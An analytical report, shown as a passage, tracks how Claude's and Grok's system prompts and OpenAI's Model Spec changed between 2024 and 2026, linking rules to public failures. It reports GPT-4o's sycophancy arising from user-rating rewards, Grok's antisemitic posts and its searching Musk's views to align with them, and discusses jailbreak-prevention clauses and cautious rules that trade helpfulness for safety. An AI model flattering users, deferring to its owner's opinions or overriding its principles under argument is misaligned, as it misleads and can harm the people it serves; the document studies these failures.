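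On July 31, 2025, Anthropic added twelve paragraphs, totaling 850 words, to the end of the Opus 4 prompt and changed little else. The prompt grew by half, to about 2,560 words, while the model stayed the same. The August 5 version has the same text.

About 420 of the 850 words concern how Claude describes itself, role play, and arguments meant to talk it out of its principles. About 250 require honest criticism of users' theories and ideas, and about 80 cover emojis, cursing and actions written between asterisks. The rest cover mental health and minors.

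In the hand counts below, a permission such as "unless the user asks" counts as both a separate clause and an exception.

| | Sonnet 3.5, July 2024 | Sonnet 3.5, November 2024 (with images) | Opus 4, May 2025 | Opus 4, July 31, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 962 | about 2,150 | 1,706 | about 2,560 |
| Clauses | about 40 | about 85 | about 75 | about 115 |
| Special-case exceptions | 4 | 7 | 6 | 10 |

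The four exceptions in July 2024 let Claude explain its code or give longer answers on request, discuss a person in a photo if the user gives the name, and mention its instructions when they are relevant. One of the six in May 2025 restricts Claude instead. Claude normally assumes that an ambiguous request is legitimate, but not when the person seems to have questionable intentions.

All four prompts have between 4 and 4.5 clauses per hundred words, and roughly one clause in ten or twelve is an exception. So over this year the number of rules rose and fell with the length of the prompt, and the share that were exceptions stayed about the same. That share would have grown if Anthropic had mostly been adding exceptions to general principles that had led to mistakes.

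### Counting letters and altered puzzles

In two of the rules it added in October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude gets things wrong. Anthropic wrote that Claude can count words, letters and characters accurately only if Claude writes a number after each one. It also wrote that Claude can "accidentally overlook minor changes to well-known puzzles" and therefore get them wrong.

A token often contains several letters, so a model does not read a word letter by letter. Writing out each letter with a number gives the model separate items to count. For long texts, Claude was to give an approximate figure instead. The puzzle rule required Claude to write out the constraints stated in the message, supporting each with quotations, so that it would answer the puzzle as written rather than the familiar version.

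The best-known counting failure is miscounting the Rs in "strawberry", a running joke about chatbots by the summer of 2024. *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt*, Breunig's earlier analysis of the Sonnet 3.7 prompt, published by O'Reilly, ties the counting rule to the same question about "raspberry". Willison's example for puzzles is a riddle by the prompt engineer Riley Goodside. In the traditional version, a surgeon says "I can't operate on this boy! He's my son!", and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In Goodside's version, the surgeon is explicitly male and the boy's father, so there is nothing to solve, but models still answer as if there were a twist.

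Anthropic states the link between these rules and the faults, but the link to the public jokes is an inference. The inference is strong for counting, because the subject matches closely, and weaker for puzzles, because no particular riddle or date stands out. Anthropic could also have found either fault in its own tests.

By February 2025, the prompt for Sonnet 3.7 no longer included the admissions, and its rules were stricter. Claude had to number every item before answering any counting question, and to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word.

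Anthropic left both rules out of the Claude 4 prompts in May. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities*, takes this as support for his theory that such rules are hotfixes. He asked the new model about "strawberry", got the right answer, and concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly trained the behavior into it.

Willison tested both faults, and his results support Breunig on only one. Sonnet 4 answered the "strawberry" question correctly in the Claude app and through the API, where Anthropic's prompt does not apply, so the model needed no instruction to get it right. It failed Goodside's riddle in both places, saying that the boy must have two fathers. Willison then put the old puzzle rule back as a system prompt, but Sonnet 4 still needed a lot of prodding to answer correctly.

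Anthropic deleted the puzzle rule even though the fault remained. It may have found that the rule did not help the new model, or decided that trick riddles were too unimportant to justify a rule in every chat. Even the evidence on counting is weak, since both men report the same single question. By 2025 that question was famous enough for a model to have learned the answer without getting better at counting.

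### The 2024 election

The Opus 4 prompt has a short notice that Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris in the November 2024 election and took office on January 20, 2025. Anthropic lets Claude share this if asked, but tells it not to mention it unless it is relevant. The notice is an exception to the rule that Claude must add, when asked who holds office, that things may have changed since its cutoff.

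It is unclear why the model needed the notice, since Anthropic gives the model's reliable cutoff as the end of January 2025, after both the election and the inauguration. Willison suggests that Anthropic had to be forceful about 2024 because Trump had spent years falsely claiming to have won in 2020, and models "got very good at saying that he hadn't". Alternatively, the training data may have held little text from the last months before the cutoff, as is common.

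Neither explanation involves a public failure by Claude, and Willison does not name one. He infers how the model probably behaved, and the link he draws is the weakest of the four examined here.

Anthropic had also written rules about elections in anticipation of the vote, before Claude could get the result wrong. On October 22, 2024, two weeks before the vote, it told Sonnet 3.5 not to speculate about current events, "especially those relating to ongoing elections". Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 3.5 시스템 프롬프트* (2024), a prompt of the same date, bars Claude from answering with certainty about events after its cutoff and uses elections as the example. The notice itself lasted several model generations. According to the AI-written report posted by jsynowiec, which is unreliable on other details, Anthropic dropped it with Sonnet 4.6.

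### The ban on opening with praise

The last rule in the Opus 4 prompt of May 22, 2025 forbids Claude to begin a response by calling a question, idea or observation good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent or any other positive adjective. Breunig describes the rule as new in Claude 4. It appeared about a month after a public failure, OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Breunig and Willison both connect the two, but Anthropic has not confirmed the link.

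The timing fits well, but Claude's rule covers only the first words of a reply, so a model could follow it and still endorse a terrible plan. Anthropic addressed that larger problem on July 31, when it told Claude to evaluate theories and ideas critically and not to automatically agree with or praise them.

The other weakness is that Anthropic had a similar rule long before the GPT-4o update. In July 2024 it banned Sonnet 3.5 from using certain openings, including "Great!" It dropped that rule in October 2024 and wrote a broader one seven months later. OpenAI's trouble may have persuaded Anthropic to bring the idea back, but Anthropic could also have done so simply because a Claude model had started praising users again. The link is therefore inferred and of moderate strength.

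The July 31 and August 5, 2025 versions of the Opus 4 prompt still included the rule. The tone section of the Opus 4.7 prompt, dated April 16, 2026 in Anthropic's archive, omits it. If Anthropic dropped the rule when it changed models, as it did with the counting rule, it could have done so with Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, with Opus 4.7, or with one of the several models between them.

### Past misbehavior, hotfixes and everything else

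Willison compares system prompts to warning signs, which usually suggest that someone once did something extremely stupid. He writes that a prompt can often be read as a detailed list of things the model used to do before someone told it not to. Breunig theorizes that such lines are temporary hotfixes.

Willison's reading works well for rules about manner. The Opus 4 prompt tells Claude several times to avoid lists, limits it to one question per response, and tells it not to explain why it declines a request because explaining "comes across as preachy and annoying". Anthropic probably wrote these rules because the model already overused lists, asked too many questions and lectured people. But users and staff could notice these habits in ordinary chats, without a news story. Of about 75 clauses in that prompt, Willison and Breunig connect only the praise ban and the election notice to public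 events.

The reading is less useful for prohibitions on serious harm, which can be precautions. Anthropic forbids Claude to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and nobody would conclude that Claude used to do so. The Opus 4 prompt also adds a 190-word paragraph on weapons and malicious code, which requires Claude to refuse even if the person "seems to have a good reason". Willison himself sees that phrase as an attempt to prevent jailbreaks, prompts designed to talk a model out of its rules.

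That paragraph also reflects a change of policy. In November 2024 Anthropic wanted Claude to describe hackers' tactics for educational purposes and to answer general questions about computer security. In May 2025 it told Claude not to explain code that someone might use maliciously, even for educational purposes. A mistake may have led to the change, but so may the models' growing coding ability or a decision to accept more refusals.

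Anthropic includes most of the product information, such as model names and the identifier developers use to reach Opus 4, because customers ask about it, and must update these details with each release. But part of the passage is corrective. Claude has to say that it doesn't know about prices and message limits and point people to the support site, which Willison reads as a way to stop Claude from inventing details about itself.

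Some clauses address a problem that the prompt itself causes. Each of the July 2024 and May 2025 prompts quoted above includes an instruction not to mention some of its contents unless they are relevant. Willison explains that models tend to talk about whatever is in their system prompt because it is often so much longer than the user's message. Adding facts to the prompt makes this problem worse.

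The additions of July 31 are the hardest to classify. One paragraph allows Claude to admit that it has found no flaw in an argument and still decline to act on the conclusion. This could be a response to users who had argued Claude out of its principles. In another paragraph, Anthropic tells Claude to describe how it functions and not what it feels, but it kept the May text that treats Claude's consciousness as an open question. That looks like a decision about how Claude should present itself. Anthropic gave no reason for either paragraph.

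Breunig's theory is easier to test than Willison's because it predicts that a corrective rule will disappear when a new model arrives. The ban on "Certainly!" did disappear with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, and the counting rule and the ban on "I aim to be direct" were both gone by Claude 4. But the rule against lists, which Anthropic added in November 2024 and extended to reports and technical documents for Opus 4, was still in the prompt for Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Either Anthropic had not trained away the habit of writing lists after 17 months of new models, or it preferred to keep the instruction in a prompt it could edit at any time.

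## April to July 2025: rules before and after the GPT-4o and Grok failures

Three public failures in 2025 affected the published rules in different ways. In late April, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, but left its existing rule against sycophancy unchanged. In May, after Grok made unprompted remarks about South Africa, xAI published Grok's prompts. In July, after Grok posted antisemitic messages, xAI deleted a line from those prompts, then added rules to address two related faults. Someone looking only for new rules would miss the GPT-4o case and see only the last step of the July one.

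### GPT-4o broke a rule that OpenAI already had

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February 12 | Added a section against sycophancy to the Model Spec |
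| April 11 | Revised the Model Spec and banned white lies |
| April 24–25 | Rolled out the GPT-4o update |
| April 27 | Edited ChatGPT's system prompt late at night to reduce the harm |
| April 28 | Began restoring the previous GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours |
| April 29 | Published a first account |
| May 2 | Published a second, longer account |
| September 12 | Released the next version of the Model Spec |
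| October 27 | Released another version, with the sycophancy section unchanged |

The section from February has about 150 words of instructions and three examples. OpenAI told the assistant not to change its stance just to agree with the user, and to act as a firm sounding board instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". The April 11 version has the same wording.

OpenAI had also tightened a related rule 13 days before the rollout. In February it prohibited lying but made an exception for white lies that were "necessary for being a good conversational partner". In April it deleted that exception and wrote that the assistant may not tell white lies even to make someone feel better. The revision that reversed this policy barely changed the document's length.

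So a missing rule was not the main problem. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' specifications, uses the episode as an example of a model failing to do so. The sycophancy section, however, deals with facts, opinions and requests for criticism, and has nothing specific on anger or impulsive decisions. Its opening sentences tell the assistant to help users and not to flatter or always agree with them. That is broad enough to cover most of what GPT-4o did, but someone at OpenAI could reasonably have wanted more detail.

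OpenAI solved the problem by going back to an older model, which it described as more balanced, so the update had made GPT-4o worse at following the sycophancy rule. Training may not have caught up with the document's sycophancy section, which was only ten weeks old, but that delay wouldn't explain the decline.

### How user ratings outweighed the rule

OpenAI's second account explains how a model can get worse at following a written rule. After a model has learned from examples of good answers, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it.

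The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed together they had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A simplified version with two signals shows how this could happen. Let p be an answer's score on the primary signal, u its score from user ratings, and w the weight on the primary signal:

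R = wp + (1 − w)u

In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a candid one on p and 3 points higher on u. If w is 0.8, the flattering answer's total is 1 point lower (−1.6 + 0.6), so training discourages flattery. If w falls to 0.5, its total is half a point higher (−1 + 1.5), so training encourages flattery. OpenAI may combine its signals in a more complicated way, but a model can start breaking the rule even if nobody edits it or stops scoring answers against it.

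Under the Model Spec, a user who wants flattery has to ask for it explicitly, but users as a group weakened this rule through their ratings without any of them asking for flattery.

OpenAI also had chances to catch the problem before launch. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the launch tests included no evaluation for it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, which it later called "the wrong call".

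The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, has much less of this. It attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and promises changes to training and system prompts, more evaluations, and more user control over ChatGPT's personality. Willison (2025), in a link post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had criticized that account as "relatively thin". He was delighted with the second and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

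Neither account proposes a new rule for the Model Spec. In the second, OpenAI wrote that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own" and that strong evaluations have to back them up. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavior problems block a launch, even if other measurements looked good.

### The change to an unpublished prompt

Late on Sunday, April 27, three days after the rollout began, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's system prompt, which it does not publish, to reduce the harm while it prepared the rollback. Breunig calls this kind of quick prompt change a hotfix. OpenAI replaced the model within about two days.

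OpenAI's accounts don't include the text of the edit, so it's unclear from them whether it added a rule against flattery, deleted an instruction that had encouraged it, or both. Outsiders can sometimes extract a prompt, but only as it reads on the day they extract it. In July 2025, Willison (2025) got what he believed was the full prompt for ChatGPT's study mode by asking for it, and remarked that OpenAI mostly doesn't seem to try to keep its prompts secret.

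The next Model Spec came out on September 12, twenty weeks after the rollout. In its notes on that version, OpenAI listed new authority levels, principles for agents, guidance on personality and several other changes, but did not mention sycophancy. In the October 27 version, the section against sycophancy has the same instructions and three examples as in April. The failure therefore had no effect on that section, unless OpenAI changed it in September and changed it back six weeks later.

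OpenAI did change some of the text around the section. By October it had added an introduction of about 100 words to the chapter on honesty. The introduction ends by describing an assistant that is "not afraid to respectfully disagree with the user or challenge their thinking". This may well be a response to the GPT-4o failure, but the link is inferred and fairly weak, because the introduction reuses the image of a "firm sounding board" from the February text and is mostly about trust and integrity in general.

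A cross-reference in the note on white lies and small talk also changed, from a section called "Be engaging" in April to "Use appropriate style" in October. OpenAI may have dropped "engaging" because it had just trained a model to please people too much, but it was also expanding its guidance on personality at the time and might have wanted a broader title anyway.

A section called "No other objectives", added in September, better matches the cause of the failure. In 2026 OpenAI described it as a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI had blamed the April failure on short-term approval, a similar incentive, though a thumbs-up measures neither revenue nor time spent. OpenAI hasn't linked this section to the failure either.

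According to the same 2026 article, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug when training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Model Spec, and changes either the model or the document. With GPT-4o, it changed the model. About a month later, its competitor Anthropic published a prompt with a rule that matched the failure more closely, forbidding Claude to open with praise.

### Grok's remarks on South Africa

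In May 2025 Grok began bringing up South Africa in replies to people who had not asked about it. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and responded by publishing its prompts on GitHub.

xAI started publishing Grok's prompt because of the failure, so there is no earlier published version to compare it with. The jump from no published prompt to a full one is an increase in disclosure and doesn't show that xAI wrote any new rules. If an unauthorized edit really caused the remarks, xAI only had to undo it.

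Igor Babuschkin of xAI gave a similar explanation in a since-deleted post, which Willison reproduces. Babuschkin blamed a prompt change on an employee who had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that xAI deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected because it believes users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do.

Publishing a prompt lets outsiders notice a bad edit only if the edit appears in the published copy. Two months later, xAI blamed its next failure on text that was not in the published copy.

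### Antisemitic posts and a deleted line

In the week of July 7, 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic tropes and calling itself "MechaHitler". This time people could read a version of its prompt from before the posts, and some suspected that a recent addition to it was the cause.

On July 10 Willison's "best guess" at the cause was a pair of instructions in the published prompt. In the first (39 words), xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when analyzing current events, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. In the second (20 words), xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, "as long as they are well substantiated". xAI removed the second instruction.

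Antisemitic tropes are not well-substantiated claims, so a model that followed all of that line, including the condition at the end, would not have posted them. Grok may have treated the first half as encouragement and ignored the condition, as models sometimes do, or the cause may have been something else.

xAI's explanation favors the second possibility. By July 12 it had published a retrospective through Grok's account, which blamed a different set of instructions. One of them told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". It resembles the deleted line, but the quoted sentence has no condition about evidence. Willison looked for it in the history of the published prompts and did not find it.

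It seems very likely that the failure led xAI to delete the line, because the timing and the subject both fit, though xAI made no statement about that particular edit. It is much less certain that the line had caused the failure, because xAI blamed other text. A company under pressure might well delete a sentence that looks bad, whether or not it did any harm.

In a comment that Willison quotes, the software developer Ian Bicking called it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update, since a small prompt change does not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Willison's post adds that even if the update did unlock the behavior, xAI must have taken a much looser approach to safety than other providers. On this view, the deletion removed a trigger but did not fix the weakness in the model.

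Bicking's argument about the model is persuasive, but the prompt could still be a cause. A model with weak training might behave acceptably under one prompt and badly under another, in which case the prompt would explain why the posts began when they did. The GPT-4o case is easier to settle because OpenAI changed the model and described the training that went wrong.

The July episode also shows that a public repository is weak evidence of which prompt is in use. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand. Willison called this "clearly not adequate for the job" and recommended updating the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. In April 2026 he described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its user-facing chat systems, but didn't explain why he left out xAI (Willison, 2026).

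### Two new rules for Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, in the middle of the trouble over the antisemitic posts. By July 15 it had acknowledged two more faults, and had changed its prompts to deal with them.

The first followed directly from the earlier failure, in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Grok has no surname, so when someone asked for it, Grok 4 searched the internet, found a viral meme about that incident, and answered "MechaHitler".

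The second problem was that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion on a controversial question, sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's posts on it before answering. Willison recorded one search for Musk's posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Hamas" or "Gaza". According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that it was made by xAI, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them.

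xAI told Grok that its responses must come from its own independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI. It also told Grok not to trust outside sources on questions about its own identity, behavior or preferences, and to avoid searching for answers to them. Both links are stated, because xAI described the faults and announced the edits in the same message. They are among the firmest links between a failure and a clause in any of these documents.

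The counts below are hand counts of the lines that Willison quotes, together with the deleted line.

| Edit to Grok's published prompts | Words |
|---|---|
| Deleted: do not shy away from politically incorrect claims | −20 |
| Added: rely on independent analysis, not on Musk's or xAI's beliefs | +29 |
| Added: do not trust or search for outside sources about Grok itself | +55 |
| Added later: "even when asked" | +3 |
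| Net change | +67 |

For these edits, turnover is 107 words. The table doesn't measure the whole prompt, since Willison picked only the additions he thought most relevant and the lines come from more than one prompt file. Among the lines whose history is clear, xAI added more than four times as many words as it deleted. xAI began the repair by deleting text, but the prompts had still grown by the time it had dealt with the consequences.

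The identity rule is an exception to Grok's normal practice of answering with the help of searches. For questions about itself, the rule tells Grok to distrust third-party sources, trust its own knowledge and values, present the identity it already knows, and not search. xAI later appended three words that extend the search ban to cases where the user wants a search. This keeps the meme out of Grok's answers and presumably also makes it harder for someone to have Grok look up criticism of itself.

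The rule also leaves Grok's identity undefined and directs the model back to whatever xAI trained into it, so it depends on that training being sound. Bicking's objection applies here too.

### Goblins in the Codex instructions

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's prompt private, but it publishes the instructions for Codex, its programming agent, on GitHub. On April 28, 2026, Willison quoted a line from the instructions for GPT-5.5 in which OpenAI forbids the model to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are unmistakably relevant to the user's question.

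The line has 25 words and contains one prohibition and one exception. Its list of creatures, which includes pigeons, raccoons and ogres, is so specific that it is unlikely to be a precaution. It almost certainly reflects creatures that a model had been mentioning in conversations about code. On content alone, the line is stronger evidence of an earlier fault than most of the rules in Claude's prompts.

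Willison's post shows that the line was there by April 28, but not when or why OpenAI added it, and it doesn't identify an earlier public incident. The link to an observed habit is therefore inferred, and there is no link to a publicized failure. The commit dates in OpenAI's repository should make it easy to find out when the line was added.

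## Mid-2025 to August 2026: rules on distress, self-harm and minors

OpenAI did not change its existing rule against sycophancy after GPT-4o flattered its users. Both OpenAI and Anthropic added much more text after reports of people harmed during mental health crises. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic expanded Claude's instructions on users' wellbeing from 95 words to 595, and those on child safety from 58 to 311. OpenAI added two sections to the Model Spec and extended another. Anthropic does not mention a death or a lawsuit in its prompts, nor does OpenAI in its summaries of its updates, so any link to one is inferred.

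### Reported deaths, an inquiry and new laws

In May and June 2025, the press reported on people who had developed delusions, or whose delusions had worsened, during long conversations with chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. On August 26, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their son and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. Other families have since brought similar suits.

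On September 11 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions for children. It demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI but not Anthropic. On October 13 California enacted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and extra protections for users they know are minors. A New York law with a similar requirement about suicidal thoughts took effect on November 5, 2025.

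| Date | Event or change |
|---|---|
| May 22, 2025 | First Opus 4 prompt, with four sentences on wellbeing |
| May–June 2025 | Press reports of delusions among chatbot users |
| July 31, 2025 | Anthropic adds a paragraph on mania and psychosis |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raine family sues OpenAI |
| September 11, 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission begins its inquiry |
| October 3, 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-5 Instant to respond better to distress |
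| October 13, 2025 | California enacts SB 243 |
| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI adds delusions, mania and emotional reliance to the Model Spec |
| November 24, 2025 | First Opus 4.5 prompt, with new rules on suicide and crises |
| December 18, 2025 | OpenAI adds principles for users under 18 |
| April 16, 2026 | First Opus 4.7 prompt, with new rules on disordered eating and child safety |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI clarifies its principles on relationships with teenagers |

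Anthropic wrote its paragraph on mania and psychosis almost four weeks before the Raine suit, so the suit can't have prompted it.

### Claude's text on wellbeing

In May 2025, Claude's instructions on wellbeing had no heading of their own. Anthropic told Claude to provide emotional support alongside accurate medical and psychological information, to avoid encouraging self-destructive behavior, and to write nothing against the person's best interests. In ambiguous cases, Claude was to try to ensure the person was happy and approaching things in a healthy way. By November 2025, the Opus prompt had a separate section marked "user_wellbeing".

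These are hand counts. The child-safety column leaves out a separate sentence Anthropic added in July 2025 on how to talk to someone who may be a minor.

| Prompt | Wellbeing: words | Wellbeing: clauses | Wellbeing: exceptions | Child safety: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | 95 | about 6 | 0 | 58 |
| Opus 4, July 31, 2025 | 173 | about 10 | 0 | 58 |
| Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | 365 | about 21 | 6 | 58 |
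| Opus 4.7, April 16, 2026 | 595 | about 29 | 8 | 311 |
| Opus 5, July 24, 2026 | 625 | about 29 | 6 | 367 |
| Opus 5, October 30, 2026 | 697 | about 34 | 8 | 367 |

In July 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph telling Claude not to reinforce the beliefs of someone who might unknowingly be experiencing mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality. Claude was to share its concerns openly, and could suggest talking to a professional or a trusted person. It also had to watch for growing detachment from reality in conversations that had started harmlessly. That last instruction closely matches press reports of people whose beliefs became stranger over weeks of chat. Most of the reported cases involved a competitor's product, and the link is inferred, but the subject and timing both fit well.

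Anthropic has expanded this rule from 78 words in July 2025 to 101 in November and 142 in the Opus 5 prompt of July 2026. In November it added, among other things, that reasonable disagreements between Claude and the person do not count as detachment from reality. This reads like a correction, since a model could apply the original rule to anyone who kept insisting that the model was wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic also told Claude not to go back over the conversation or its own earlier behavior when it raises a concern, which may be a similar correction.

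Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) reproduces the prompts of November 24, 2025 and January 18, 2026, which have identical wellbeing sections. Since August 2025, Anthropic had removed the instruction to provide emotional support and the general ban on content against the person's best interests. According to the AI-written report that jsynowiec posted, the smaller Haiku 4.5 kept the phrase about emotional support. If so, Anthropic didn't drop it from every model at once.

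Most of the new text in November is about suicide and self-harm. If someone asks about either for information or research, Claude answers and then offers help in finding support. But if the person has mentioned distress or a difficult experience and asks for something they could use to harm themselves, Claude withholds the information and addresses the distress. These rules appeared in the Opus prompts within three months of the Raine suit, and the rule on withholding information matches the suit's allegation about suicide methods. The link is inferred and of moderate strength, because Anthropic wasn't the defendant and any company with a widely used chatbot had reason to review its rules on suicide that autumn.

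Anthropic may also have taken expert advice. In a December 2025 account of its work on users' wellbeing, it described working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention on how Claude should handle these conversations. The account came out after the November prompt, and Anthropic left the section unchanged in January, so it doesn't show that the association influenced the wording.

The section grew by another 230 words between January and April 2026. Anthropic told Claude not to recommend substitutes for self-harm that use pain or physical shock, such as snapping a rubber band. It also told Claude not to promise that a crisis helpline is confidential or won't involve the authorities, because that varies. Nearly 90 of the 230 words are about eating disorders. Some of the new text may have arrived with Opus 4.6 in February, but *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus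 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) lists the passage on disordered eating as new in April. Anthropic's general rule against encouraging self-destructive behavior had already mentioned "disordered or unhealthy approaches to eating" in May 2025, and the April passage turned part of that rule into an instruction for a particular situation.

### Eight exceptions

The April 2026 section has eight exceptions, by a hand count. Some change Claude's usual practice, and others change another rule in the same section.

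| Situation | What Claude would otherwise do | What the exception requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of disordered eating | Answer questions about diet and exercise | Give no exact figures, targets or step-by-step plans anywhere else in the conversation |
| Distress, plus a request for information usable for self-harm | Give factual information | Withhold it and address the distress |
| Safety planning with someone who has suicidal thoughts | Give specific advice | Name no methods, even to say what to put out of reach |
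| A factual question about suicide | Answer with few caveats | Add a note that the topic is sensitive, with an offer of help |
| The person asks for resources after such a question | Name no specific resources | Name them |
| A suspected crisis | Ask a question if it would help | Ask no safety-assessment questions |
| A clear crisis | Express concern and offer to provide resources | Offer the resources directly |
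| A reasonable disagreement with Claude | Watch for detachment from reality | Don't treat the disagreement as a sign of it |

In May 2025, Anthropic's wellbeing text had only general principles, with no exceptions. Anthropic had six of the current exceptions in place by November 2025 and has added the ones for disordered eating and safety planning since January.

Between July 2024 and July 2025, the share of clauses that were exceptions stayed about the same in Claude's prompt as a whole. In its rules on wellbeing, that share rose from zero to more than a quarter in eleven months. So the pattern Copes describes, in which people respond to problems by adding exceptions, fits those rules much better than it fits the earlier prompts.

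Five of the eight make Claude more cautious, which can make it less helpful. Someone who mentions a difficult week and then asks about the safe dose of a painkiller might get a conversation about their feelings when they only had a headache. Anthropic accepts more errors of this kind to avoid failing to recognize that someone is suicidal, which can't be undone. That seems reasonable, but the rule's threshold is low because "a difficult experience" covers a lot of conversations.

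The rule on disordered eating closely matches a known failure. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after users reported that it had given them dieting advice, including calorie targets. Anthropic's ban on exact figures would have prevented this. The ban applies even when Claude means to help set healthier goals, because Anthropic thinks such details could trigger or encourage disordered tendencies. But the rule came almost three years after Tessa was withdrawn, so the link is a weak inference. Anthropic could have found the same problem in its own tests or learned of it from a clinician. The instruction not to refer people to NEDA's helpline, which also closed in 2023, appeared in the Opus prompts just as late.

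### Two rules that disappeared and came back

The Opus 5 prompt of October 30, 2026 contains two rules on mental health that are missing from the July 24 prompt. The first tells Claude to avoid reflective listening that reinforces or amplifies negative emotions. The second tells Claude not to ask safety-assessment questions when it suspects a crisis, but to express its concern and offer resources. Comparing only the Opus 5 prompts is not enough to show that Anthropic first wrote these rules between July and October.

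Both rules were nearly a year old by then. Anthropic added them to its Opus prompts between August 2025, when the Opus 4 prompt had neither, and November 2025, when the Opus 4.5 prompt had both. They also appear in the Opus 4.5 prompt of January 2026 and the first Opus 4.7 prompt, from April 2026. The 72 words that Anthropic put into the Opus 5 prompt by October 30 are identical to those in the Opus 4.7 prompt of the same date, and differ from the November 2025 version only by a corrected typo, "crises" to "crisis".

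In reflective listening, a counseling technique, the listener repeats or rephrases what someone has said to show that they understand it. A chatbot can overdo this. If a person writes that nothing will ever get better, restating the thought may sound like agreement. GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 was a related fault and may have influenced Anthropic's rule, but the rule came several months later, so the link is weak.

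Clinicians ask safety-assessment questions, such as whether someone has a plan, to judge how much danger the person is in. The ban on them is surprising, since suicide-prevention training usually teaches people to ask directly about suicide. Anthropic doesn't explain the ban in the prompt. A plausible reason is that a clinician can act on the answers, for example by staying with the person or arranging care, and Claude can't. A series of such questions could also feel like an interrogation, or imply that Claude can make a clinical judgment. The rule looks more like the result of deliberation about what a chatbot should do than a quick reaction to a news story.

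Anthropic probably left both out deliberately in July. In the Opus 4.7 prompt, the ban on safety-assessment questions is in the same paragraph as the instruction about promises of confidentiality. Anthropic kept a slightly shorter version of the confidentiality instruction for Opus 5, so someone must have edited that paragraph and removed the part about crises. The July prompt also has a new opening sentence that puts a distressed person's wellbeing before the task they asked for, and Anthropic may have considered that sufficient.

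Another possible reason, based on Breunig's theory of hotfixes, is that Anthropic trained Opus 5 to behave this way without instructions and then found that it still needed them. Anthropic restored the rules while the model stayed the same, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the rules may have moved for a while into text that Anthropic doesn't publish. An incident between July and October could have prompted Anthropic to restore the rules, but it can't have inspired their wording.

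These 72 words add 144 words of turnover but no net growth when each prompt is compared with the next, from Opus 4.7 in April to Opus 5 in July and October, because they are counted once as added and once as removed.

### Child safety

From May 2025 to January 2026, the Opus prompts had the same two sentences on child safety. The first told Claude to be cautious about content that someone could use to sexualize, groom, abuse or otherwise harm children, and the second defined a minor. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic replaced them with a separate block of text, which it labeled as critical, and five listed rules:

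1. Claude never creates romantic or sexual content involving minors or directed at them, or content that helps with grooming, secrecy or isolating a child from trusted adults.
2. If Claude finds itself mentally reframing a request to make it appropriate, it must refuse.
3. Claude must not add assumptions that make a request seem safer, such as reading amorous language as platonic.
4. If a minor indicates an intent to sexualize themselves, Claude must not help, and must go on refusing related advice on matters such as photo editing or posing.
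5. After refusing a request on grounds of child safety, Claude must treat every later request in the conversation with extreme caution.

The rules about continued refusal and later requests are exceptions. Normally Claude would help someone edit a photo and wouldn't hold an earlier request against them. Willison singles out the rule on later requests in his comparison. Like the rule on disordered eating, that rule makes something said early in a conversation affect every later reply.

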